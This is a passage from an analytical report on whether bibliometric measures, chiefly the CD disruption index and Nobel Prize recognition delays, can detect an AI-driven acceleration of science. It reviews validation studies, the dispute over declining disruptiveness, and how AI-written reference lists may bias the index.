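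There is a strong case for excluding these records, but a study must still decide how many references to require. The most common minimum is one. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, required five because very short reference lists often belong to editorials and comments. That rule excluded 11 percent of their papers, and a minimum of ten would have excluded 25 percent.

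Some analysts then convert scores into ranks within each publication year, as *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) does. This works well for comparing papers of the same age because it cancels out the growth in *n_k*. Ranks cannot show acceleration, however, because the average rank is the same every year whatever scientists discover.

The debate over team size shows how these decisions can combine to affect a result. Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams produce more disruptive papers than large ones, and a later study by Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli found the opposite. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, point out that the two studies differed in their database, citation window, treatment of outliers and statistical controls, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. They ran the analysis with every defensible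 combination of these choices. Small teams' papers were more disruptive fairly consistently, but by so little that Leibel and Bornmann question whether the difference matters in practice. Anyone who uses CD to claim that science has sped up could do the same and report how many combinations show a rise.

### Whether the index finds what experts call breakthroughs

Wu, Wang and Evans gave the best-known evidence in favour of the index. In their 2019 article, papers that had won a Nobel Prize scored on average in the top 2 percent of all papers. They also ran a small expert survey, which Lin and colleagues reanalysed in 2025. Twenty scientists in five countries each named three to ten papers that had disrupted their field, and as many that had developed it. The disruptive papers had an average CD of 0.21, and the developing papers −0.011.

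Lin and colleagues summarise the agreement with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random paper from one group scores higher than a random paper from the other. Guessing would give 0.5, and the survey gave 0.83. That is a good result, but it comes from 20 people, who had seen an example of each kind of paper before they answered. More importantly, the scientists were sorting famous papers into two types. A researcher looking for acceleration needs to separate major discoveries from ordinary work, which the survey did not test.

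The Nobel result is a better test, and it depends on the window. Fang and Evans could not find enough detail in the 2019 article to repeat the calculation exactly, so they tried it two ways on about 310 prizewinning papers published between 1945 and 2009.

| Nobel papers | Citations in first five years | All citations to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CD | 0.02 (top 7%) | 0.167 (top 2.3%) |
| Median CD | −0.006 (near the middle) | in the top 6.4% |
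| Average rank among papers from the same journal and year | 52nd percentile | 74th percentile |

Counting all citations gives roughly the 2019 figure. With a five-year window, most Nobel papers score below zero, and a few extremely disruptive ones pull up the mean. The last row is the fairest because it compares each paper with others that had the same time to collect citations. By CD5, the average Nobel paper is ordinary for its journal. These journals are selective, which makes the comparison demanding, but a measure meant to identify great discoveries early should do better than the 52nd percentile.

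Two studies from late 2026 extended the test to other honours. Both calculated the probability that an honoured paper scores higher than an ordinary one. Huang and Xie used 47 million papers from OpenAlex, while Zhou and colleagues used 10.7 million from Microsoft Academic Graph, all published since 1990. The fourth column shows 1D, a new index that Huang and Xie propose.

| Honoured papers | CD (Huang and Xie) | CD (Zhou and colleagues) | 1D (Huang and Xie) | Number of citations (Zhou and colleagues) |
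|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nobel Prize | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| Physical Review milestones | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

CD does worse than guessing for the *Science* breakthroughs in both studies. The studies disagree about whether it beats guessing for the Lasker Awards and the physics milestones, and it's hard to say why because they differ in database, period and filters. A plain citation count does far better than CD in every row. That comparison is somewhat unfair to CD, as Zhou and colleagues admit, because honoured papers are nearly always highly cited. Some of those citations may also have come after the honour.

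The 1D index may succeed largely because it reflects citation counts. Huang and Xie calculate it by scoring the focal work against one reference at a time and averaging the results, so a long reference list no longer automatically lowers the score. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) show how citation counts affect it in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Suppose that a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. At most 100 papers can cite both, so the score against that reference can't be lower than 0.8. A highly cited paper will therefore score high against most of its references, whether or not it disrupted them. Of the 511 Nobel papers that Lin and colleagues scored, 107 had a negative CD, but 106 of those had a positive 1D. Zhou and colleagues also found that 1D rates reviews above original research, and that adding it to the citation count barely improved the identification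 of honoured papers. None of the eight indices they tested met both of their main criteria, which were to beat guessing for every kind of honour and to add information to the citation count.

Bornmann and colleagues tested the index on a much broader set of judgments than prizes. The specialists who recommend papers for F1000Prime, a later name for the F1000 service, attach tags such as "new finding", "technical advance" or "confirmation". If CD measures disruption, a higher score should go with more of the four tags that indicate newness and fewer of the four that don't. CD moved in the expected direction for five of the eight tags, when four would be expected by chance. Higher scores went with slightly fewer "new finding" tags, although that tag is the most obvious test. The variant that requires five shared references moved in the expected direction for six tags. However, the tags describe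 newness rather than disruption, and a paper can report something new without displacing earlier work.

The five-reference variant also did well in physics. Bornmann and Tekles (2020), in *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness*, compared 39 papers that the editors of *Physical Review Letters* had chosen as milestones with the rest of the 44,812 articles the journal published between 1980 and 2002. The milestones scored about one standard deviation higher on CD, more than two higher on the five-reference variant, and more than three higher on citations (on a logarithmic scale). The editors chose the milestones with at least ten years' hindsight and may have looked at citation counts, which would widen the gap on citations. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that the original formula is not the best one available.

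Kim and colleagues drop the three counts and instead train a neural network on paths through the citation network. The model learns two lists of numbers, or vectors, for each paper. One places the paper among the work that came before it, and the other places it among the work that came after. The further apart the two vectors point, the more disruptive the paper. Because the vectors depend on the whole citation network, a single missing citation barely changes them.

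Kim and colleagues tested this measure and CD on 302 Nobel papers and 278 physics milestones, controlling for citation count. A paper ten percentile points higher on the new measure had 34 percent higher odds of being a Nobel paper and 23 percent higher odds of being a milestone. CD had no detectable effect on either. The researchers also scrambled the citation network, changing which papers were linked but keeping each paper's number of citations and references. Nobel papers still had high CD scores, which suggests that those scores came mostly from the number of citations and references, but scores on the new measure fell sharply. The new measure is probably the better detector, although citations remained a much stronger predictor than either measure. It is also harder to audit, because nobody can work out a score by hand and the vectors have to be relearned as new papers arrive.

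### Why good papers get bad scores

CD scores differ from expert judgements partly because experts honour more than one kind of work. In 1995 a group led by Eric Cornell and Carl Wieman cooled rubidium atoms until they merged into a single quantum state, a Bose-Einstein condensate. Soon afterwards Wolfgang Ketterle's group made a sodium condensate more than a hundred times larger. The three shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics. The sodium paper has a CD of −0.55, because papers that cite it usually cite the rubidium paper too. That score describes the sodium paper's place in the literature reasonably well, but it is a very bad guide to the paper's importance.

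Nobel papers are unusually common at both ends of the scale and rare near zero. Lin and colleagues (2026) show that dropping the minus sign raises the probability that a Nobel paper outscores an ordinary one from 0.78 to 0.89. An ignored paper scores about zero, while an influential paper that develops earlier work scores well below zero. Fang and Evans give the example of the first observation of gravitational waves from colliding neutron stars, which falls in the bottom 1 percent. If AI helped scientists make many more discoveries of that kind, the average CD would go down.

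Simultaneous discoveries can also get misleadingly low scores. Suppose that two teams make the same breakthrough and that 100 later papers cite both teams' papers and nothing earlier. Each team's paper has a CD of 1. If the first team had cited the second team's paper, all 100 papers would move from *n_i* to *n_j*, and the first team's score would drop to −1. Kim and colleagues found that the ten landmark papers whose scores on the two measures differed most all reported simultaneous discoveries.

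A paper can also have a high CD for reasons other than disruption. Fang and Evans found that in about 74 percent of the citations that count as disruptive, the later paper cites neither the focal work's references nor any of the papers that had built on it. Authors often cite software, datasets and statistical methods this way, as tools picked up from elsewhere. Larrègue and Gingras examined the data behind a 2026 article in *Science* and found that the countries with the largest share of papers with a CD above zero were Iraq, at 57.5 percent, and Nigeria, at 56 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for China. They suggest that the index reflects differences in referencing habits, such as replacing internationally known references with local ones.

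### Displacing the most-cited reference

Lin and colleagues, in the paper that reanalysed the expert survey, argue that people have misunderstood what the index measures. Their argument starts by splitting the formula into two factors:

CD = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j) × 1 / (1 + n_k / (n_i + n_j))

The first factor is the variant without *n_k*. The second shrinks as the references are cited more relative to the focal work. In the original example, the factors are 0.33 and 0.30, which multiply to 0.10.

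Citations are spread very unequally across a paper's references. In a sample of 1,000 papers, the most-cited reference had on average 40 percent of all the citations to a paper's references. The size of *n_k*, and with it the second factor, therefore depends largely on that one reference. In a typical case it has 119 times as many citations as the focal work, which makes the second factor about 0.01. Only about 1 percent of papers have more citations than their most-cited reference. On this reading, CD measures relative innovation, meaning how far a paper displaces its most-cited reference as the answer to a question, as light bulbs displaced candles. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. Its most-cited reference is Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's paper from the same year, which wrongly proposed a triple helix.

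The arithmetic is sound, and it explains both the many scores near zero and why a great paper that cites an even greater one gets a low score. The claim about replacing old answers is weaker. Lin and colleagues support it by showing that 52 percent of about 49,000 highly cited, highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference, against 1.4 percent expected by chance. But scientists mostly cite work in their own field, so papers that displaced nothing would also be far above 1.4 percent and would have been a better comparison. Some of the paper's own examples don't fit either. The 1995 discovery of a planet orbiting a Sun-like star scores 0.21, and its most-cited reference is a survey of how many such stars have companion stars, which the discovery didn't make out of date even though it became more famous.

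The index therefore reliably records whether a paper has drawn citations away from the most popular work it cites, or has drawn more citations than that work. This makes it sensitive to which works scientists cite, and AI is changing that. Suppose the study in the first example had used an AI tool and cited the paper describing it, which 20,000 other papers also cite. Even if none of the 60 papers that cite the study also cite the tool's paper, *n_k* rises from 140 to 20,140 and CD falls from 0.10 to 0.001. If many of them do cite it, CD turns negative. Something similar has already happened in computer science, where a landmark 2014 paper on detecting objects in images, known as R-CNN, counts as non-disruptive because 41 percent of the papers that cite it also cite AlexNet, the neural network it was built on. As more scientists use and cite the same few AI systems, CD could fall across whole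 fields even while their discoveries become more frequent.

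## Whether the fall in the disruption index is real

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had been growing less disruptive for decades. They compared average CD5 from year to year across about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010 the average for papers fell from 0.20 to zero in the life sciences and from 0.54 to 0.04 in the social sciences (Newig, Rose and colleagues, *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences*, 2026). According to INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, more than 300 media outlets covered the study, and politicians cited it in US Congressional hearings and White House speeches. If the fall is real, it provides a baseline for detecting a rise caused by AI, but if the index fell for reasons unrelated to science, it could rise for such reasons too.

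### Records that scored 1 by accident

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the fall to records with no references, which score 1 as soon as anyone cites them. The 2023 study's histograms left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score because a bug in seaborn, the plotting software, silently dropped the largest values. The yearly averages still included them.

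A few records with no references can dominate an average, because they score 1 and most other scores are close to zero. Suppose every ordinary paper scores 0, and zero-reference records make up 20 percent of a database in one year and 2 percent in a later one. The average falls from 0.20 to 0.02 although science has not changed. Holst and colleagues found that the share of these records shrank over the decades. When they removed everything that scored exactly 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents became much smaller.

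Park, Leahey and Funk tried to allow for changing citation habits with a regression, a statistical model that estimated the effect of publication year while holding field, number of references and other factors constant. But their model assumed that each extra reference changes the score by the same amount, so it missed the jump in scores at zero references. When the critics added a yes-or-no variable for having no references, the share of the variation in scores that the model explained rose from 15 to 95 percent. Nearly all the variation among the 40 million papers therefore came from whether the database listed any references for them.

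The critics also checked the original documents of 100 randomly chosen papers and 100 patents that the data listed as having no references. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite something, and concluded that the fall in the index mostly reflected better record-keeping.

### What survives the correction

*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted it, according to their university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The title had become milder, stating that faults in the data "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, still says that almost the entire decline disappears, but adds that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

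The original team replied in the same issue. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, an earlier version of that reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) ran the critics' regression on the 2023 data and found that papers' predicted CD5 still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They then added a control for the score each paper gets when a computer shuffles citations at random. The table gives both teams' estimates of the fall from the mid-1940s to 2010 for papers and from 1980 to 2010 for patents.

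| | Original regression | Control for zero references | Further control for shuffled citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, critics (SciSciNet) | 0.16 | 0.04 | – |
| Papers, original team (Web of Science) | – | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Patents, critics | 0.37 | 0.16 | – |
| Patents, original team | – | 0.155 | 0.068 |

For patents, the two teams agree almost exactly. Controlling for zero references removes more than half of the fall and leaves a fall of about 0.16. For papers, the fall under the same model is twice as large in the Web of Science as in SciSciNet, a free database that the critics used because the Web of Science is closed.

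Park and colleagues correctly point out that the critics' own table shows a statistically significant decline, which the critics did not discuss. But with tens of millions of papers, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more.

### Where the two sides still disagree

Both teams find a smaller fall than the 2023 study reported, but they disagree about whether the remaining fall matters. Park and colleagues call a fall of 0.082 large because it is close to the gap between the average paper, at 0.040, and the average Nobel-winning paper, at 0.131. But 4.3 percent of the papers in their data score exactly 1, which adds about 0.043 to the average, so the other papers must average roughly zero. The comparison also implies that an ordinary paper from 1945 was about as disruptive as a modern Nobel winner, which gives reason to doubt that the index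 measures the same thing in both periods.

The controls also make the remaining fall look larger than it would on a plain chart. In the regression, a field's predicted score is 0.0083 higher for each extra author on its average paper. Teams grew throughout the period, which offset part of the fall in the plain averages. This may be why the critics see an almost flat line in the averages while the reply reports a substantial decline.

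Researchers also dispute the quality of the databases. Among papers in both SciSciNet and the Web of Science, 22.6 percent have no references in SciSciNet, compared with 4.6 percent in the Web of Science. Park and colleagues fault the critics for including every type of document. About 20 percent of the matched sample is not research, including editorials, obituaries, book reviews and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Such items fell from 40 to 8 percent of the sample between 1945 and 2010, which by itself would lower the average disruption index. The 2023 study included only research articles.

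This is a strong objection to the critics' sample, but it does not show that the original data were sound. The reply's own comparison of the databases shows that SciSciNet lists references for about a quarter of the papers that have none in the Web of Science. The critics say they reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and reached the same conclusion. Funk says they reconstructed it improperly, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Outsiders can't easily check who is right because licensing rules kept the team from publishing the paper-level data.

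The teams also disagree about whether to keep works that really cite nothing. Park and colleagues included them deliberately, because a work that opens a new field may have nothing to cite. Their examples include the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement and Dennis Gabor's paper on holography. For patents, they say the critics' check of 100 documents found only one citation that the study should have counted, and that the others were to sources it had deliberately excluded, such as foreign patents and scientific articles. Both positions are defensible, but a yearly average that depends on rare works that cite nothing will also be affected by any works wrongly recorded as citing nothing.

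Finally, the two groups interpret the shuffled citations differently. The shuffling, like Kim and colleagues' scrambling, keeps each paper's number of citations and references. Holst and colleagues found that the average CD fell almost as much in the shuffled networks as in the real one, so random citing was enough to produce the decline. Park and colleagues answer that the formula should give this result, because after shuffling hardly any later paper cites both a work and its references. The score then depends almost entirely on *n_k*, the number of papers that cite only the references. When they used the variant without *n_k*, the real average fell while the shuffled one stayed flat. This supports a real change in how authors cite, but in making the argument Park and colleagues also concede that growth in the volume of citations can push the original index down.

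### Longer reference lists

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) examines citation inflation, the growth in the number of papers and in the length of their reference lists, which by itself changes citation measures. The number of papers grew by about 3.3 percent a year and references per paper by 1.8 percent, so total citations doubled every 13.6 years.

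The number of papers that cite a given work tends to grow with the number published. The number that cite only the work's references grows with both the number published and the length of its reference list. The ratio of the second number to the first therefore grows in proportion to the length of the list, which moves the disruption index (CD) towards zero. A fixed citation window doesn't prevent this, because it reduces both numbers by similar proportions.

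Average reference lists grew from 9 entries in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. In the earlier example, 40 papers cite only the study, 20 cite both the study and its references, and 140 (*n_k*) cite only the references. If *n_k* alone grows in proportion to reference lists, from 140 to about 358, CD falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tested whether longer reference lists push disruption (CD) scores towards zero. From 2011 the journal *PNAS* offered a longer online-only format, PNAS Plus, with the same review process. PNAS Plus articles had 57 references on average, against 41 in the ordinary format, but similar team sizes and citation counts. Their CD scores were slightly closer to zero, and the longer reference lists explained the whole difference. The researchers also simulated a growing citation network.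 The average CD fell while reference lists kept growing, and began to rise when the researchers capped every list at 34 entries.

Citation inflation probably explains part of the fall in CD for papers, but not all of it. Among papers with 5 to 50 references, Petersen and colleagues estimated that CD was about 0.06 lower for those with 50 than for those with 5. References per paper rose about fourfold over the whole period. If the same relationship held throughout, longer reference lists would account for a fall of nearly 0.04, a little under half of the 0.082 fall. The original team's control for shuffled citations removes a similar amount. The comparison is rough because the regression already includes a simple control for the number of references.

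Petersen and colleagues also examined 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. After controlling for references, citations and team size, they found no meaningful trend, apart from a tiny rise after 2008. Park, Leahey and Funk object that the steepest decline came before 1995, and that the sample left out papers with fewer than ten references, some of which may be disruptive. In their own regression, 0.064 of the 0.082 fall in the index came before 1995 and 0.018 in the following 15 years. The later years matter most for a 2020s baseline, and in those years the fall is small or absent.

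### The 105 studies

The strongest evidence that the decline is more than a fault in one database is that many other studies have found one. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Three of its five authors are Park, Leahey and Funk. The five collected 1,587 works that cited any of four well-known articles on disruption, two of them by members of the original team, added others by hand, and kept those with data on trends. They included studies that found no decline, but they also wrote the summaries, in which they sometimes argue with the critics.

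Most of these studies aren't independent confirmation, because they use the same index or a close variant. If longer reference lists lower the index in one database, they will lower it in the others. Twenty-seven of the studies used SciSciNet or Microsoft Academic Graph, the database SciSciNet is derived from. In its reply, the original team said the SciSciNet data had severe quality problems.

Studies that avoid citations are more informative. One analysed the text of US patents and found that by 2010 their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Others measured how often new firms displaced old ones, or how much new car models and mobile phones resembled earlier products. Three covered Brazilian forró music or Japanese woodblock prints. Citation inflation cannot explain these results, but few of them concern science. The 2023 study also found a fall in the variety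 of words in paper titles, but some decline would happen anyway, because a field reuses more words as it publishes more titles.

The inventory also lists exceptions: disruption rose in AI research after 2014, in fetal surgery, and in economics papers that used machine learning after 2010. Wu and colleagues argue that an error in the formula would not produce such patterns. However, citation inflation need not affect every field equally, since a young field has few heavily cited predecessors and its *n_k* may stay small. The economics result comes closest to suggesting that AI tools make research more disruptive, but it has the same weakness, because papers that import a new method have fewer predecessors in their own field.

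### What a real fall would mean

Even a real decline in average disruption need not mean fewer major discoveries. One study in the inventory, covering 41 million papers, found that the share with a CD index above zero fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent by 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Growth in the number of minor papers would produce this pattern, and AI could lower the average further by adding more of them.

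Newig and colleagues go further and deny that disruption is a good measure of progress at all, especially in the social sciences. They cite an analysis of 761 major breakthroughs, including Nobel-winning ones, which found that virtually all of them built on earlier knowledge. They also describe four kinds of paper that could get a high CD without displacing anything:

- papers that give an old idea a new name, so that later authors cite the new name and forget the earlier work;
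- famous papers that authors cite as a ritual;
- papers that omit relevant earlier work, perhaps through carelessness;
- reviews that summarise a literature so well that later authors cite only the review.

Newig and colleagues propose tests of these hypotheses but don't run them. The last hypothesis fits Fang and Evans's finding that reviews scored slightly above the papers they reviewed after records with no references were removed. Social scientists also cite many books that citation databases don't cover, which would inflate scores further. The argument explains why social science papers score higher than others, but not why their scores fell, unless reviews or missing books became less common.

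Policymakers may act on the index anyway. Larrègue and Gingras report that a 2026 article in *Science* used it to link declining disruption to the lack of mandatory retirement for academics.

### What AI writing does to the index

The dispute shows how easily a correction can exceed the effect researchers are looking for. In the critics' regression, adding one variable removed three-quarters of the fall in the average CD of papers. A change of two percentage points in the share of zero-reference records would move the average CD by about 0.02, more than the entire 0.018 fall the original team finds between 1995 and 2010. Science would therefore seem to accelerate if a database began to import many records without their references, and a real acceleration could disappear from the index if the database filled in missing references.

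AI is now changing papers' reference lists. An estimated 89 percent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, according to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). CD5 depends on the references of later papers, so AI writing in 2025 also affects the scores of papers that people wrote without AI in 2020. For every paper published since the start of 2018, the five-year window extends past the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so even the years just before AI writing are not a clean baseline.

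AI-assisted papers seem to have longer reference lists. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to identify AI-assisted papers among 69,209 health informatics articles. These papers cited more references than other recent papers, on a wider range of topics. The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference, because researchers who used AI were also more likely to work outside English-speaking countries.

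The effect of longer reference lists on the index depends on how long a field's lists already are. Huang and Xie found that the average CD is positive for papers with few references, turns negative at about 11 or 12, and then rises back toward zero. In fields with short lists, longer ones would lower the average. In fields where most papers already cite dozens of works, they would change it little or even raise it slightly, which could be mistaken for faster science. Petersen's simulation suggests that the index would probably also rise, again misleadingly, if journals capped reference lists to stop AI from padding them.

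Language models choosing references tend to pick highly cited papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to fill each gap with the same number of real papers. The models' choices were older than the human authors' and had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. The bias was stronger where the human authors had contrasted their work with a rival's. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the median paper they cited had between 359 and 1,132 citations, compared with a median of 50 to 100 in those fields.

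Citing famous references raises *n_k*. If the references in the example study were 3.6 times as popular, roughly the ratio Liu and colleagues found for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, *n_k* would rise from 140 to about 500 and CD would fall from 0.10 to 0.04. A paper that began at −0.10 would rise to −0.04, so the effect on a field's average would depend on how many of its papers started on each side of zero.

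More uniform reference lists would distort CD more, because they change *n_i* and *n_j*, the counts in the numerator. Suppose that 10 of the 40 papers that cite the example study but none of its references also cited a standard work that the study cites. Those 10 papers would move from *n_i* to *n_j*, making both counts 30, and CD would drop from 0.10 to zero. The variant that leaves out *n_k* would also drop to zero.

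Invented references push scores the other way, upward. An invented reference links to nothing in a database, so it can't connect later papers to earlier ones. If every reference in a paper were invented, the paper would score 1, like any other record with no references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* describes a published paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. It also reports thousands of suspected cases in the biomedical literature, though these are probably a small share of all references.

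The evidence on what scientists do with AI conflicts with the tests of models working alone. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) covered 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who adopted AI cited younger, less-cited and more varied work. This may be because scientists reject a model's obvious suggestions, or because AI search tools lead them to papers they would otherwise have missed. The tests also gave conflicting results on the age of the papers that models favour. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that an earlier experiment by Algaba, one of the critics of the 2023 study, found that models favoured recent work. Nobody yet knows whether AI writing will raise or lower the index overall.

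Analysts can still rule out some false signals. They could expose the problems that misled readers of the 2023 study by using one fixed copy of a database, limiting it to research articles and reporting the share of records with no references each year. Recalculating the index from ten randomly chosen references per paper would remove most of the effect of longer reference lists. Shuffling the citations would show how much of a change comes from the number of citations alone. None of these checks can correct for reference lists becoming more uniform, because the data look the same whether a discovery or a writing assistant changed which works authors cite together.

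## Reading Nobel delays and other prize records

Prize committees ask experts which work matters, so changes in citing habits affect prizes much less than they affect the disruption index. But a count of Nobel winners can't show acceleration, because the number of awards is almost fixed. Researchers have instead looked at the recognition lag, the time between a discovery and its prize, reasoning that a committee with plenty of good recent work to choose from shouldn't need to reward much older work.

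### Measuring the delay

An analyst dates each discovery, subtracts that year from the year of the award, and fits a trend to the resulting delays. Dating the discoveries takes judgement, because the Nobel committees don't routinely name the publications they are honouring. For *The Nobel Prize delay*, Francesco Becattini, Santo Fortunato and four colleagues used the Nobel Foundation's website where it gave enough detail, and otherwise searched the laureate's publications for the one most relevant to the prize.

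They found that the delay had grown faster than a straight line would, so they fitted an exponential curve:

delay = c × e^(αt)

Here *t* is the year of the award, *c* is a constant and α is the yearly rate of growth. The best-fit α was 0.012 in physics and 0.008 in both chemistry and medicine. At those rates the delay doubles about every 58 years in physics and every 87 years in the other two fields. The change is easier to see in the share of prizes that came quickly or slowly.

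| | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years of the discovery, before 1940 | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| Within 10 years of the discovery, after 1985 | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| More than 20 years after the discovery, before 1940 | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| More than 20 years after the discovery, after 1985 | 60% | 52% | 49% |

The team also ran a logistic regression, which models how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change over time, and found that long waits became more common in all three fields. In physics, the odds of a wait of more than 20 years rose from about 1:8 before 1940 to 3:2 after 1985, or roughly 3 percent a year.

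Clancy got a similar result from *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, which links 545 laureates to their prizewinning papers. For each award year, he calculated the share of those papers that were less than 20 years old, then smoothed the series with a ten-year average. The share fell from about 90 percent before the 1970s to close to 50 percent by 2015. The trend has continued since. In the decade to 2023, the average wait was 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*.

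Both series arrange the prizes by the year of the award. Arranging them by the year of the discovery would give a very different chart because of right truncation. Any discovery from 2016 that already has a Nobel Prize waited at most ten years, while discoveries from that year that will win later are not in the data yet. Such a chart always shows the delay dropping sharply near the present, which someone could easily mistake for faster recognition in the age of AI.

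The age of the laureates is a simpler measure because birth dates are not in dispute. 杜 and 王 (2026), in *664位自然科学类诺奖得主，走过了怎样的基础研究之路*, counted every science laureate up to this October. The average age at the award was about 50 in the early 1900s and 67.9 between 2001 and 2026. But age at the award also depends on the scientist's age at the time of the discovery. *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?* finds that this age rose by about ten years over the twentieth century. In medicine, at least, longer waits for the prize explain most of the recent rise. Akst, in *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards*, reports that the medicine laureates of 1983 to 2015 were 7.6 years older than those of 1950 to 1982, although both groups had done the winning work at about the same age.

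The early decades may be a poor baseline for Nobel delays. Alfred Nobel's will asked for prizes to go to those who had brought the greatest benefit "during the preceding year". Committees rarely managed that, and *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* counts only four physics prizes that came within a year of the discovery. But the will gave the first committees a reason to prefer recent work, so delays may have grown partly because later committees took the instruction less seriously.

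### Choosing the date of a discovery

Studies disagree about the average wait for a Nobel partly because they measure it from different starting points. The dataset that Clancy used gives 17 years from the prizewinning work to the award. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends*, which counts from the earliest key research, gives about 20.

The gap can be far wider for a single prize. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, examined the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 and found 33 awards for the discovery of a new phenomenon. In 14 cases, theorists had predicted the phenomenon before anyone observed it. The median wait for these prizes was 52 years from the prediction but only seven from the observation. For example, theorists predicted the Higgs boson, a particle, in 1964, and it was observed at CERN in 2012. The prize came in 2013, 49 years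 after the prediction and one year after the observation. In the other 19 cases, scientists observed something unexpected and explained it later. The median wait for these was 20 years from the observation and 15.5 from the explanation. Schindler attributes this delay to the time physicists need to accept a new explanation of a surprise.

AI could therefore change the delay without changing the number of major discoveries. If AI tools produced predictions faster than laboratories could test them, the wait from prediction to prize would grow. Tools that helped scientists explain odd observations sooner would probably shorten the wait from observation to prize.

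The 2026 science prizes show how much the choice of date matters. The medicine prize went to Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel for optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen nerve cells on and off. The physics prize went to Francis Halzen, who proposed using Antarctic ice to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, and led the IceCube observatory, which detected high-energy neutrinos from distant space. The chemistry prize went to Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai, who found reactions that strongly favour one of the two mirror-image forms many molecules have, including a reaction whose product speeds up its own formation. The dates for chemistry come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026).

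| 2026 prize | Earliest key step | Latest key step | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optogenetics | 2002, a light-sensitive channel protein from algae | 2005, control of nerve cells with light | 21 to 24 |
| IceCube | 1988, the proposal to use polar ice | 2013, detection of the neutrinos | 13 to 38 |
| Mirror-image chemistry | 1986, Kagan's first reactions | 2003, Soai's reaction that gave only one form | 23 to 40 |

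The average delay for the three prizes is 34 years from the earliest step and 19 from the latest. Shoba (2026), in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries*, reports that all three had waited two to four decades, which is true of IceCube only if the delay is counted from the original idea. A series that changed its choice of starting date partway through could show a big change in delay for that reason alone. An analyst should report both dates for every prize, or at least choose the starting date the same way each time.

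### Fewer great discoveries or a longer queue

Fortunato explained the delay by saying that science had begun "scratching the bottom of the barrel". The science writer John Horgan quotes him in Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* and takes the trend as support for his own thesis that physics has already made its greatest discoveries. An earlier draft of *The Nobel Prize delay* concluded that groundbreaking discoveries were becoming rarer in fundamental science, but the published version says only that this may be happening, and only in physics.

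Some argue that something must have happened to physics itself, because the delay grew faster there than in medicine, while longer lives, longer training and growing numbers of scientists should affect every field about equally. This reasoning applies only to the difference between fields, which is small compared with the rise shared by physics, chemistry and medicine. By 2023, chemistry had the longest delay, and nobody has suggested that it is running out of discoveries faster than physics. Physics is also the field where theory can run decades ahead of experiment, as it did with the Higgs boson, so a committee that waits for confirmation will record long delays.

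The rival explanation is a growing backlog of prizeworthy discoveries. A simple queue shows what this would do to the delay. Suppose that a committee honours one discovery a year, that scientists make one prizeworthy discovery a year, and that ten are waiting. If the committee always honours the oldest, every discovery waits ten years. Now suppose that scientists start making 1.5 a year. For ten years the delay doesn't change at all, because the committee is still working through discoveries from before the rise. After that, each award uses up only two-thirds of a year's discoveries. Every twelve months, the date of the work that the committee is honouring moves forward by only eight months, so the delay grows by a third of a year every year. In general, for a committee that honours the oldest first,

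growth in delay per year = 1 − (discoveries honoured per year ÷ prizeworthy discoveries made per year)

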